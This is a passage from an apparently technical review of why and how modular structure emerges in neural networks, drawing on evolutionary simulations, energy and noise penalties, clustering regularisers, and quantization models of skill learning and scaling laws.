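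Jarvis and colleagues call the pathways functional modules and argue that reuse and modularity are more compatible than researchers had assumed. The pathways are identifiable parts with predictable learning curves, but they are not functionally modular in the usual sense, because removing one damages several sub-tasks. Such parts might be useful in a theory of learning, but they would be less useful to interpretability researchers who hope to study one sub-task at a time.

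Adding a second hidden layer did not change the overall pattern. All the first-layer neurons stayed active for every input, so that layer was effectively linear, and the gating took place in the second. However, the results matched the theory less closely. Across 100 runs, both the ReLU networks and the gated networks varied in when their weights aligned with the data, and they did not always learn the best features. Jarvis and colleagues therefore compared a typical run of each kind instead of predicting every curve exactly. The two networks' outputs still agreed on the plateaus.

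### Where the gates come from

The most serious objection to this view is that its theory doesn't explain how the gates are learned. Saxe and colleagues treat them as part of the dataset, specified for each input before training begins. A real network has to learn which inputs should activate which neurons, and this may be most of what feature learning involves.

Saxe and colleagues reply that the race itself indicates which gates are likely to emerge. If a large network contains many possible gating schemes at the start, the one that learns fastest should dominate. But they leave inferring the gates to future research. The modified XOR task supports their reply, since the faster scheme correctly predicted what the ReLU network would do, although the researchers had to think of both schemes first.

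For the task with three contexts, Jarvis and colleagues narrowed the options by proving which gates a network with one hidden layer can use. A ReLU neuron uses the same weights to decide whether to activate and to calculate its output. Suppose it has weights p₁ and p₂ for two items and q₁ and q₂ for two contexts. For the neuron to be active only for item 1 in context 1 and item 2 in context 2, p₁ + q₁ and p₂ + q₂ must be positive, while p₁ + q₂ and p₂ + q₁ must not be. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two. Similar arguments eliminated every scheme except two, one with pathways open in single contexts and the other with pathways open in pairs. Jarvis and colleagues simulated both, and only the second, which was faster, matched the ReLU network.

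This comes close to deriving the gates from training, but it relies on a very regular task in which the gates stay constant from the start. Jarvis and colleagues also tried to recover the gates without prior analysis. They recorded which inputs activated each hidden neuron at intervals during several training runs, then clustered neurons with similar patterns. Four clusters reproduced the gates from their theory. The method finds gates in an already trained network, so it can describe the result of the race but not predict it.

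AGF might supply part of the missing explanation. A ReLU neuron without a bias is active when w·x is positive, so its gate depends only on the direction of its weights. In a two-layer network, AGF describes how dormant neurons settle into their directions, and so how their gates form, before they grow. The race reduction could then describe their growth. In deeper networks, a neuron's gate also depends on the layers below it, which may still be changing. Attention has the same difficulty. An induction head's pattern is useful only once an earlier head supplies the right information, so the pathways that open the gates have to be learned as well.

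## The view that modules arise from costs, noise and changing tasks

A race between pathways favours reuse, so it tends to produce shared parts rather than separate ones. Other researchers argue that fitting the data is not enough to favour modules, and that some further pressure is needed.

A network that has to copy two inputs, x₁ and x₂, to two outputs could give each input its own hidden neuron. Or it could compute x₁ + x₂ in one neuron and x₁ − x₂ in another, then recover both inputs in the next layer. Both solutions have zero loss, and there are many more ways to mix the inputs than to keep them apart, so modules will be rare unless something penalizes mixing. Evolutionary biologists encountered this problem first, because living things are highly modular while networks evolved in simulations usually are not.

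### Goals that change but keep their parts

In 2005, the biologists Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules evolve because environments change in a modular way. In one of their simulations, small neural networks evolved to recognise patterns on an artificial retina four pixels wide and two pixels high. The left and right halves could each contain an "object", one of a chosen set of patterns. When the goal was always to report whether both halves contained an object, the evolved networks were not modular. When the goal kept switching between "both halves" and "either half", the networks developed one module for each half, plus a small final part that changed whenever the goal did.

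Biologists call these modularly varying goals, because each new goal combines the same sub-goals in a different way. Kashtan and Alon suggested that repeated switching moves the population to a region where good networks for each goal lie close together, and that the networks in this region are modular.

A linear network with two inputs, two outputs and four weights illustrates the idea. The first goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into (1, 1), and the second is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). Copying each input to its own output achieves both. For the first goal alone, the network can also set all four weights to ½, which halves the sum of the squared weights from 2 to 1. The network with the smallest sum for the second goal also mixes the inputs, with weights of ½ from each output's own input and −½ from the other. Only the copying network needs no change when the goal switches.

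The example also suggests why modules can decay when the goal stays the same. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) notes that even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that make it fitter but less modular. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues exactly solved a simple model of evolution under varying goals and used it to explain why modules appear quickly and why populations can evolve much faster than under a constant goal.

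It is less clear how much of the modularity in nature this explains. The 2007 study found that bacteria from more variable environments have more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questions the link. Environments would also have to change in the right way and often enough to produce modularity.

### The cost of connections

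Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether modules might be a by-product of selection for fewer and shorter connections. Connections in a brain take material to build and energy to run, so evolution should favour networks that save on them, even when the goal never changes.

Clune and colleagues used the same retina task with the goal fixed at "both halves". Each network had up to 14 hidden neurons in three layers, and populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations. In 50 trials, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. In another 50, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of the connections. The cost counted in only a quarter of selection decisions, so that performance would matter more. The table gives medians, except for the percentage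 of trials.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, they took networks that already performed perfectly on one goal and switched them to the other. The modular networks adapted faster, even though they had not been selected for adaptability.

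To find out why selection for performance alone had not produced modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect performance at every level of modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favor modular ones. Among the perfect networks with low costs, however, those with the lowest costs were the most modular. Modules did not evolve when mutations were simply made to delete connections ten times as often as they added them, so the effect required selection against connections.

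The connection cost improved performance here, perhaps because it left fewer parameters to tune. That advantage may be specific to evolutionary search, which often failed to find a perfect network for this task. Obtaining 50 perfect networks for "both halves" took 320 trials without the cost and 110 with it.

Connection costs also raised Q on a task with no separate sub-tasks, reporting whether any four pixels were on, though by less than on the original task. A high Q therefore partly reflects the connection cost itself, and the split between left and right inputs is better evidence of functional modules. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that connection costs also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy, which made them adapt faster still.

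### From evolution to gradient descent

In 2022, a small research project aimed to extend these ideas to modern networks by proving "selection theorems" for modularity, general statements of when an optimisation process will produce modular systems. Its members first tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's retina result and failed. Their networks were not modular whether or not the goal varied, across many mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules. They had not copied the original selection rule exactly, but an effect as general as the theory suggests should not depend on such details.

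One explanation they gave was that their search may have been unable to find modular networks. Another was that switching repeatedly between the same two goals may have selected networks tuned to that particular switch, which need not be modular. They proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set of goals that share the same sub-goals, so that no goal would repeat.

The project also needed a definition of a modular change in goals. Under its first definition, two goals differ modularly if a network that performs well on one and a network that performs well on the other can share all their weights outside a single module. A commenter pointed out that a large network may need only a tenth of its weights for either goal. One could then call that tenth the module, and any two goals would satisfy the definition.

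Another reader tried the random-goal idea with gradient descent. One network received two MNIST digits side by side and learned to output their sum, x + y. A second network learned ax + by, where a and b were random whole numbers between −8 and 8, excluding zero, that changed every ten epochs. For the last 10 of its 100 epochs, a and b were both 1, so the two networks finished on the same task.

The test for modules changed one digit and measured how far the network's activations moved, relative to their size. If each digit had its own module, activations for the other digit would stay the same. This relative change was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the varying one, over about four runs of each. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the score would also fall if all the activations became less sensitive to both digits. Some runs with varying goals failed to learn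 the task at all.

The project's members gave a reason to doubt that modular networks win simply because small parts are easier to train than a large whole. The loss measures only the combined output, so if one module is accurate and another is not, gradient descent may move the accurate one away from its best setting to compensate for the other's errors.

### Exact conditions for modular representations

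Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced such general arguments with a condition that one can check for any dataset. They studied a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input in a hidden layer and then reconstructs it:

z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out, with z ≥ 0

The entries of s are the sources, which are the variables that the network has to represent, and z holds the activity of the hidden neurons. There are more hidden neurons than sources. Activity can't be negative, because a biological neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Among all the networks that reconstruct the sources perfectly, the theory looks for the one with the lowest energy cost:

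E[‖z‖²] + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

Here λ sets the price of large weights. The representation is modular if each hidden neuron depends on at most one source.

The bias b_in determines whether one neuron that mixes several sources needs more or less energy than separate neurons that encode the same sources equally strongly. A neuron with incoming weights w and bias b has activity w·s̄ + b, where s̄ is the sources with their averages subtracted. To keep the activity from going negative, b must be at least −min(w·s̄), where the minimum is over the dataset. The bias adds b² to the neuron's average squared activity, so the neuron uses the least energy when its bias is the smallest allowed.

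Dorrell and colleagues proved that the optimal representation is modular if and only if separate neurons are cheaper for every w that mixes at least two sources:

(min w·s̄)² + Σ_{j≠k} wⱼwₖE[s̄ⱼs̄ₖ] > Σⱼ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

The first term is the cost of the mixed neuron's bias, and the right-hand side is the cost of the separate neurons' biases. The middle term accounts for correlations, since a neuron that adds two positively correlated sources varies more in its activity. The formula assumes that the sign of each source is chosen so that its minimum is no further from the average than its maximum. If even one w violates the inequality, the optimal representation contains mixed neurons.

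The weight penalty coefficient λ does not appear. For a given strength of encoding, the weight penalty is lowest when different sources use orthogonal directions in the hidden layer. Modular codes always do this, but so do many mixed codes. The weight penalty therefore never disfavors modular codes here, but only the activity penalty can make them necessary.

### Two sources, with and without a missing corner

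Each dataset has two sources that range from −1 to 1. In the first dataset, the four combinations of −1 and 1 are equally common. The second has eight examples: (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) twice each, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) once each. Its sources are never both −1. In both datasets, the sources average zero and are uncorrelated, so the middle term of the inequality is zero. The table compares a neuron that adds the sources, w = (1, 1), with two neurons that each encode one source.

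| | All four corners occur | (−1, −1) never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value of s₁ + s₂ | −2 | −1 |
| Bias of the mixed neuron | 2 | 1 |
| Bias of each separate neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Average squared activity, mixed neuron | 6 | 2.5 |
| Average squared activity, two separate neurons | 4 | 3.5 |

In the first dataset, the mixed neuron needs a bias large enough for when both sources are at their lowest. The inequality is 4 > 2, and it also holds for every other mixture, so the optimal code is modular. In the second dataset, the sources are never at their lowest together, so the mixed neuron needs only half the bias. The inequality becomes 1 > 2, which is false, so the optimal code includes mixed neurons. One mixed neuron can't encode both sources by itself. The proof shifts a small part of the separate neurons' encoding into it, which saves energy and still lets the network reconstruct both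 sources.

The condition can also be stated geometrically. Let F be the matrix with the squared minima (min s̄ⱼ)² on its diagonal and −E[s̄ⱼs̄ₖ] elsewhere. The code is modular if and only if the surface yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 lies within the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point. F is the identity matrix in both examples, so the surface is a circle of radius 1. In the first dataset, the circle fits inside the square formed by the four corners. In the second, an edge from (−1, 0) to (0, −1) cuts off one corner and passes about 0.71 from the centre, so part of the circle lies outside the hull. A small enough cut would miss the circle and leave the code modular.

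If every combination of extreme values occurs, the sources always separate, even when they are strongly correlated. Earlier theory assumed that sources must be statistically independent to separate.

Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea in nonlinear networks, which the theorem does not cover. One network with 25 hidden ReLU neurons received 9-by-9-pixel images with one pixel lit, and had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and its position within that region. With penalties on weights and activity, the hidden neurons divided into one group for each answer. Removing several combinations of region and position from one corner of the data made neurons mix the two variables, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Without the ReLU and the penalties, the neurons mixed the variables from the start. Error was negligible in every setting, so the modules did not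 reduce accuracy on this task.

Because the theory assumes perfect reconstruction, a single rare data point can decide whether the code is modular. In one test, all four corners occurred, but one had a probability of only 1%. When the penalty for reconstruction errors was high, the representation was modular. When the penalty was lower, the best representation reconstructed the rare corner badly and mixed the sources. The theory also describes only the best possible representation, not how training reaches it. Its modules are neurons that each represent one variable, rather than groups of neurons that carry out a computation.

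### Noise that grows with activity

The firing of real neurons is noisy, and the noise tends to grow with the firing rate. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, showed that noise of this kind can produce modular wiring in networks with several layers. Their main task had four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was fully connected at the start. During training, they added random noise to each neuron's activity h, with variance

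σ²|h|^α

When α = 0, the noise is additive and its size does not depend on the neuron's activity. When α = 1, its variance is proportional to activity, as in a Poisson process. When α = 2, its standard deviation is proportional to activity.

Qian and colleagues counted modules by grouping neurons that received input from the same sources. Networks trained without noise or with additive noise had no clear groups. Networks trained with α = 1 or α = 2 had four groups, one for each function. A linear network trained to copy its inputs stayed mixed even with α = 2.

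The bias again helps explain why. Suppose two hidden neurons must pass on two independent inputs that range evenly from −2 to 2, and the noise has α = 2. If each ReLU neuron carries one input, it needs a bias of 2 to stay positive, and the total noise variance at the output is about 10.7σ². If the neurons instead carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, each needs a bias of about 2.8, and the total rises to 18.7σ². A linear network needs no bias, so the total is 2.7σ² either way. The ReLU result matches Dorrell and colleagues' condition, because these inputs reach every combination of their extreme values.

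Noise has a price. As Qian and colleagues increased its strength in a small network, the wiring became more modular but the test error rose. They therefore derived a penalty that has a similar effect without adding any noise:

Σ Wᵢⱼ²|hⱼ|^α

The sum, called the weighted-activity regulariser, covers every connection in the network, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer. The regulariser produced modules with α = 1 or α = 2, but not with α = 0, where it becomes ordinary weight decay, which penalises squared weights. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. Tanh and sigmoid activation functions weakened the effect, because they flatten out when their input is large.

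The penalty could also confine mixing to the layer where the task required it. In one version of the task, two of the inputs had to be mixed before the network applied the four functions. The trained network mixed them in its first layer and kept four separate streams after that. When the task required mixing the outputs instead, the network mixed them only in the last layer.

Finding modules in this way takes a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input makes no difference. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples grows roughly as D·m^D for D inputs, where m is the number needed for a single input. With m = 10, this is 40,000 examples for four inputs and 800 million for eight. Their experiments also showed exponential growth.

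Networks with modules built in can learn from much less data. In another experiment, a network with a separate branch for each of two inputs learned a bell-shaped function from two quarters of a disc, and it usually predicted the other two quarters almost as well. A fully connected network did much worse on the unseen quarters. So the weighted-activity penalty can produce modules, but it does not provide the reduction in training data that makes modules attractive.

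### Penalising connections between groups

The most direct approach is to choose the groups in advance and train the network to keep them apart. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured how well a layer separates with its clusterability:

C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

With k equal groups, random weights give a C of about 1/k. Ordinary networks scored little better, even after a search for the best groups. With two groups, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 reached about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random weights. The language model Pythia-70m also scored 0.60 with two groups, but with four it scored 0.24, slightly below the random value of 0.25.

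Golechha and colleagues raised these scores by adding a term to the training loss that rewards clusterability. They usually divided each layer into four groups arbitrarily, because a careful choice made no difference by the end of training. Two epochs of this training raised Pythia's score for four groups to 0.97. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with its groups completely separate, and it seemed to use the same wave-based method as ordinary networks.

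On CIFAR-10, they then removed every connection not needed to recognise a given class and counted the parameters that remained. The remaining circuits had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. The penalty acted on only a tiny fraction of the network's connections, so removing those connections can't account for the difference. The network must also have reorganised the rest of its computation.

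The groups did not specialise any more than before. In the image classifier, some groups could recognise a particular class on their own, but so could some groups in the ordinary network. In the language model Gemma, trained on chemistry questions, neither version had groups that specialised in a type of question. Groups in the clustered GPT-2 were worse at making correct predictions alone than those in the ordinary one. Like Béna and Goodman's two-part network, these networks had a modular structure without a corresponding division of labour.

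Golechha and colleagues report no loss of performance in most of their tests, but the clustered Gemma did worse than the ordinary one. For GPT-2, they measured how far they could separate each layer before performance began to fall, so they avoided a loss there partly by stopping before that point. They also argue that separating the groups limits the range of functions a network can express. This might matter more for models with little spare capacity.

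### Whether ordinary training applies these pressures

Standard training includes weaker versions of some of these pressures, but seldom in the form that worked in the experiments.

Weight decay is the closest thing to a connection cost, but it penalises the size of weights rather than their number, and often favours more connections. If two inputs carry the same signal, two weights of ½ have the same effect as one weight of 1, with half the penalty. Dorrell and colleagues' theory and Qian and colleagues' experiments both indicate that weight decay alone does not separate a network into modules.

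Many networks use ReLU, which keeps activity from going negative, but GELU allows slightly negative values, and training rarely penalises activity. The sampling noise in SGD disturbs the weight updates rather than the activity of individual neurons, so Qian and colleagues' argument does not apply to it directly. Dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, is closer to the noise they studied because the noise it adds grows with activity. It also produced modular wiring in their task.

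The role of changing goals is harder to judge. A language model is trained on a different problem in almost every example, but each step changes its weights only slightly, towards values that do well on average. It does not adapt fully to one goal before training on the next, as an evolving population can. The mechanism in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) may be a closer parallel. In that paper, a single network of genes has to produce new patterns of activity in some conditions while preserving old ones in others, and modules keep these demands from interfering. A neural network trained on many tasks has to meet similar demands, although gradient descent can also achieve this by reusing neurons, as it did in the three-context task.

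Ordinary networks have low clusterability, which suggests that any pressure on them to become modular is weak. But clusterability is based on connections between neurons, so it would miss a module that exists only as a subspace.

Even where the pressures are strong, they may act at a stage of training that AGF does not describe. In a two-layer ReLU network, the weighted-activity penalty for neuron i with α = 2 is aᵢ²E[σ(wᵢ·x)²]. It depends only on that neuron's own weights, so neurons would still interact only through the residual. The penalty scales as the fourth power of the neuron's size and utility as the second, so for a neuron of size 0.001 the penalty is about a million times smaller relative to utility than for a neuron of size 1. It would have almost no influence on which feature a dormant neuron finds, and would reorganise features only after the neuron had become active. A plain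 activity penalty scales as the second power, like utility, so it could change which feature comes first or keep a neuron dormant permanently. This may be why it left some of Qian and colleagues' neurons inactive.

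## The view that modules mirror separate skills in the data

Predicting text takes many skills that have little to do with one another. Knowing how to continue a number sequence does not help a language model close a quotation. If the data require many such skills, a network might acquire a separate mechanism for each one, even without noise, changing goals or a penalty on connections. A theory of learning would then need only a list of the skills, with how often each is useful and how hard it is to learn.

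### Many sudden steps, one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this idea to reconcile two observations about large models. Their average loss falls smoothly, as a power law, when they have more parameters or more data, yet individual abilities often appear suddenly. The model calls each skill a quantum, meaning an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. It makes three assumptions:

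- A network has either learned a skill or not, and its performance depends only on which skills it has learned.
- Networks learn the most useful skills first.
- The share of examples that use the k-th skill follows a power law, pₖ ∝ 1/k^(α+1).

Suppose each example depends on a single skill, and the loss on that example is b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

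Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + C/n^α

where C is a constant. The table works this out for α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1. The last column assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

| Skills learned | Loss | Share of the remaining loss removed by the latest skill | Training time, relative to the first skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 61% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 10% | 100 |
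| 100 | 0.0060 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

Every step is sudden, but the later steps are so small compared with the remaining loss that the curve looks smooth.

The same reasoning gives a scaling law for each resource. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with the number of parameters N as N^(−α). If every skill requires the same number of relevant examples, the loss falls more slowly with the dataset size D, as D^(−α/(α+1)), because a dataset contains few examples of rare skills. With α = 1, cutting the loss tenfold takes ten times as many parameters or a hundred times as much data.

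### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial dataset in which the skills are separate by design. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, which the network has to discover. The answer is the parity of those three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. Subtask frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4.

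During training of two-layer ReLU networks with 10 to 500 hidden neurons, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each subtask, while the average loss fell smoothly. Networks with more neurons or more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The loss fell as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the 0.29 the theory predicted. One reason is that learning times grew as pₖ^(−0.81) instead of pₖ^(−1), so rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. But this would raise the exponent only to about 0.35, so it explains only part of the difference.

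The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. For a few tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They interpret the second pattern as several skills helping to predict the same token, but acknowledge that a smooth process without discrete skills might be a simpler explanation.

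To look for individual skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, while the scaling of the loss implies 1.08. However, the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and on the parity task it gave about 1.1 when the true exponent was 1.4. It also groups examples rather than parts of the network, and similar gradients are only indirect evidence that the model handles two examples with the same mechanism.

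### A solvable model of separate skills

The quantization model assumes that skills appear suddenly but does not derive this from gradient descent. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, did so for a simplified model of the parity task:

f(x) = a₁b₁g₁(x) + a₂b₂g₂(x) + … + a_N b_N g_N(x)

The function gₖ gives the correct answer, 1 or −1, when control bit k is on, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore has every skill from the start and only has to learn how strongly to use it. Let Rₖ = aₖbₖ be the strength of skill k, with a target of 1. If aₖ and bₖ start equal, then in units of one over the learning rate

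dRₖ/dt = 2pₖRₖ(1 − Rₖ)

This is the equation for a mode in a deep linear network, with the skill's frequency pₖ in place of the mode's strength in the data. Each skill follows its own S-shaped curve and reaches half its final strength at time

ln(1/Rₖ(0) − 1) / (2pₖ)

With α = 0.6 and equal starting strengths, the second skill takes about 3 times as long to learn as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long.

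The network learns each skill independently because the control bits make only one of the functions gₖ non-zero on any input, and the skills share no weights. The loss therefore splits into one term per skill on any training set, however small. In modular addition, by contrast, the waves separate only when one averages over all pairs of numbers.

An ordinary network has no such guarantee. It must discover each gₖ, and one neuron can contribute to several skills. To account for the discovery time, Nam and colleagues fitted a single constant to a network that learned one skill. This constant slowed the model down by a factor of 22. With it, the model predicted well when a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons would begin to learn each of five skills. They made similar predictions for data and width after estimating that a skill required about 800 examples and four neurons. A transformer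 trained with α = 0.9 also learned the k-th skill after a time proportional to k^1.9, as the theory predicts.

The real networks took longer than the model to finish learning each skill, because several neurons contributed to it and some of them grew slowly. Small networks also sometimes used their neurons for a rare skill instead of a more common one. Nam's thesis, *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks* (2024), explains why the model works as well as it does. The network learns the skills in stages, so they hardly interfere with one another even though its architecture does not keep them apart. By this reasoning, the model should be less accurate when skills have similar frequencies, because the network would then learn them at about the same time.

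### Sums of many features

Later work dropped the built-in skills and the control bits. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, studied the target

a₁σ(v₁·x) + a₂σ(v₂·x) + … + a_Pσ(v_P·x)

where the inputs are Gaussian and the directions v₁ to v_P are orthogonal. A two-layer network with the same activation function has to find these directions from a random start. All the features affect every input, so several directions can attract the same neuron.

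Ren and colleagues proved that the features nevertheless develop almost independently under SGD. As in AGF, dormant neurons barely interact, and learned features no longer contribute to the residual.

The order in which the network learns the features depends partly on chance. For one choice of σ, a neuron finds a direction of strength a in about 1/(8am) units of time, where m is their initial squared overlap. A direction of strength 0.8 with a squared overlap of 0.001 takes about 156 units. A weaker direction of strength 0.6 takes about 104 if its closest neuron starts with a squared overlap of 0.002.

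If the strengths follow a power law, aₚ ∝ 1/p^β with β above ½, the network learns the p-th direction after a time proportional to p^β, up to logarithmic factors. The loss falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the network runs out of neurons. With β = 1, the tenth direction takes ten times as long to learn as the first, and the loss is proportional to 1/t. The quantization model explains smooth loss curves in the same way, except that the features it predicts will be learned late are rare rather than weak.

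The proof requires the number of directions to be at most a small power of the input dimension d. It also requires an even activation function with no component of degree two, which makes the plateaus long and helps keep the features separate. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) covers quadratic activation functions, for which the plateau lasts only about log d. The loss again follows a power law when the strengths decay smoothly.

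These results apply to training on a stream of new examples. For a fixed set of n examples, Defilippis and colleagues proved that the error in the recovered directions falls as (n/d)^(−1+1/(2γ)) when the strengths decay as 1/i^γ and γ is above ½. With γ = 1, four times as much data halves the error. No method can improve on this rate, which holds until there is enough data to find all the directions. Ren and colleagues got the same exponent for the number of examples when they adjusted the learning rate to the amount of data. However, their method needs many more examples in high dimensions.

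### Modular networks for modular tasks

If a task divides into separate skills, a network with a matching module for each one should need less data. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, tried to calculate the saving. They treated a network as a linear function of its p parameters, as in the lazy regime. The target has infinitely many components, of which the network can adjust only p. They assumed that the share of the target beyond its reach is

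(p + 1)^(−1/Ω^m)

where m is the number of dimensions in which the input varies and Ω is a constant above 1. With Ω = 2 and 1,000 parameters, this share is 3% for one dimension, 42% for three and 81% for five. In this model, the number of examples required to reach a given error grows exponentially with m.

In their modular network, each module receives only a b-dimensional projection of the input, and the network sums the modules' outputs. If the target has the same form, b replaces m in the formula. The share that the network cannot fit is then 3% for b = 1, regardless of the full input's dimension. When there are more examples than parameters, the expected test error no longer depends on m. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the number of examples required does not depend on m either.

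This conclusion holds only for a fixed number of parameters. Each module's projection contains m × b weights, so a network that has to learn its projections needs more parameters as m grows. The number of examples should therefore grow at least in proportion to m, which is also the general limit for multi-index models. Linear growth would still require far fewer examples than exponential growth.

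The calculation also leaves out how the modules find their projections, since a linear model's features are fixed. In practice, modular networks often fail to find the right ones. Boopathy and colleagues therefore add a step before ordinary training. For each module, they search for a projection that lets the network fit the training labels with the smallest weights, assuming that the wrong projections make the labels harder to fit. They then train the whole network by gradient descent.

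They tested this method on targets that are sums of sine waves, each along its own direction. A modular network trained this way needed fewer examples than an ordinary network, and its projections lined up with the true directions. A modular network with random starting projections did worse than the ordinary network. In a nonlinear version with five modules, however, the ordinary network did worst, with a test loss of 1.30, compared with 0.56 for random projections and 0.39 for their method.

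In Compositional CIFAR-10, each input is several photographs joined together, and the network has to classify all of them. After the preliminary step, each module responded to a single photograph. The trained network was more accurate than both the ordinary network and a modular network with random starting projections, and it could classify class combinations that had not appeared in training.

The amount of data required still grew with the dimension of the task. Boopathy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks in high dimensions. Modules can therefore be useful for a modular task, but gradient descent from a random start may not find them even when the architecture provides one for each skill.

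### Skills that build on one another

In all these models, either each example uses a single skill or the contributions of different skills add up. But real skills often depend on one another, as InceptionV1's car detector shows. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a graph of dependencies might describe skills better than a list. Nam and colleagues state that their model cannot represent nonlinear interactions between skills, and Boopathy and colleagues list summing modules as a limitation of their work.

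Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, changed the parity task to include such dependencies. Several control bits can now be on at once, and the answer is then the parity of all the bits that the selected subtasks use. Their main experiment had four simple subtasks of four bits each and a composite task that covered all 16 bits.

The network learned the simple subtasks first, even though the five tasks were equally common. The quantization model would predict that a network learns equally common tasks at about the same time. Of 40 networks with two hidden layers, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. When the training data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 did.

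The likely reason is that learning the parity of 16 unknown bits directly is extremely hard, whereas a network that already computes four parities only has to combine them. Depth also helped. Only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task, and those that did learned it much more slowly. But the simple subtasks sped up learning in these shallower networks too, so passing results from one layer to the next cannot be the whole explanation.

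*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar dependence in a two-layer network with 50 hidden neurons. The network had to compute the parity of one pair of bits, the parity of another pair, and the parity of all four bits. It began to learn the third task only when it had mastered the other two.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extends the quantization model to skills with prerequisites. In its theory, the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that require the skill and κ is its difficulty given what the network has already learned. For example, a network that can square numbers can compute x⁸ by squaring three times, so κ for x⁸ is much lower than for a network that can't. At each stage, the network learns the available skill with the highest p/κ.

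The theory implies that the same skills can depend on one another in one dataset and not in another. Suppose a composite skill is three times as hard to learn directly as the simpler skill it could build on. If the composite skill is 1.1 times as common as the simpler one, the simpler skill has the higher p/κ, so the network learns it first and can then reuse it. If the composite skill is five times as common, the network learns it directly. Minniti and colleagues observed this switch in a parity task arranged as a tree. The network learned the simpler skills first at a ratio of 1.1, but learned most of the composite skills first at a ratio of 5.

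Scaling can still follow a power law with these dependencies, but only if the number of skills grows with depth in the hierarchy while their frequency falls at a matching rate. Minniti and colleagues built these rates into their parity data. The exponents they measured for network size were within 6% of the predictions. Those for the amount of data were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve they fitted.

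They also studied a three-layer transformer that learned from 300 examples to write numbers in English words. They extracted 13 candidate skills from its training history and used them to build a simpler model, which matched 85% of the transformer's next-word predictions. The rarer skills tended to appear later. However, naming numbers follows a short, known procedure, and they have not tested the theory on ordinary text, where skills may develop gradually.

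The main gap in this theory is that it does not supply κ, which is defined using the direction in weight space that builds the skill. That direction is not known in advance. For the transformer, Minniti and colleagues used a rough substitute, the number of groups of neurons that changed as the skill developed. The theory can therefore explain the order in which skills are learned once someone has identified the skills and estimated their difficulty, whereas AGF calculates both for a two-layer network.

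Separate skills in the data also need not become separate parts of the network. When Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, the networks often used some of the same neurons for both.

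## The view that trained networks are entangled

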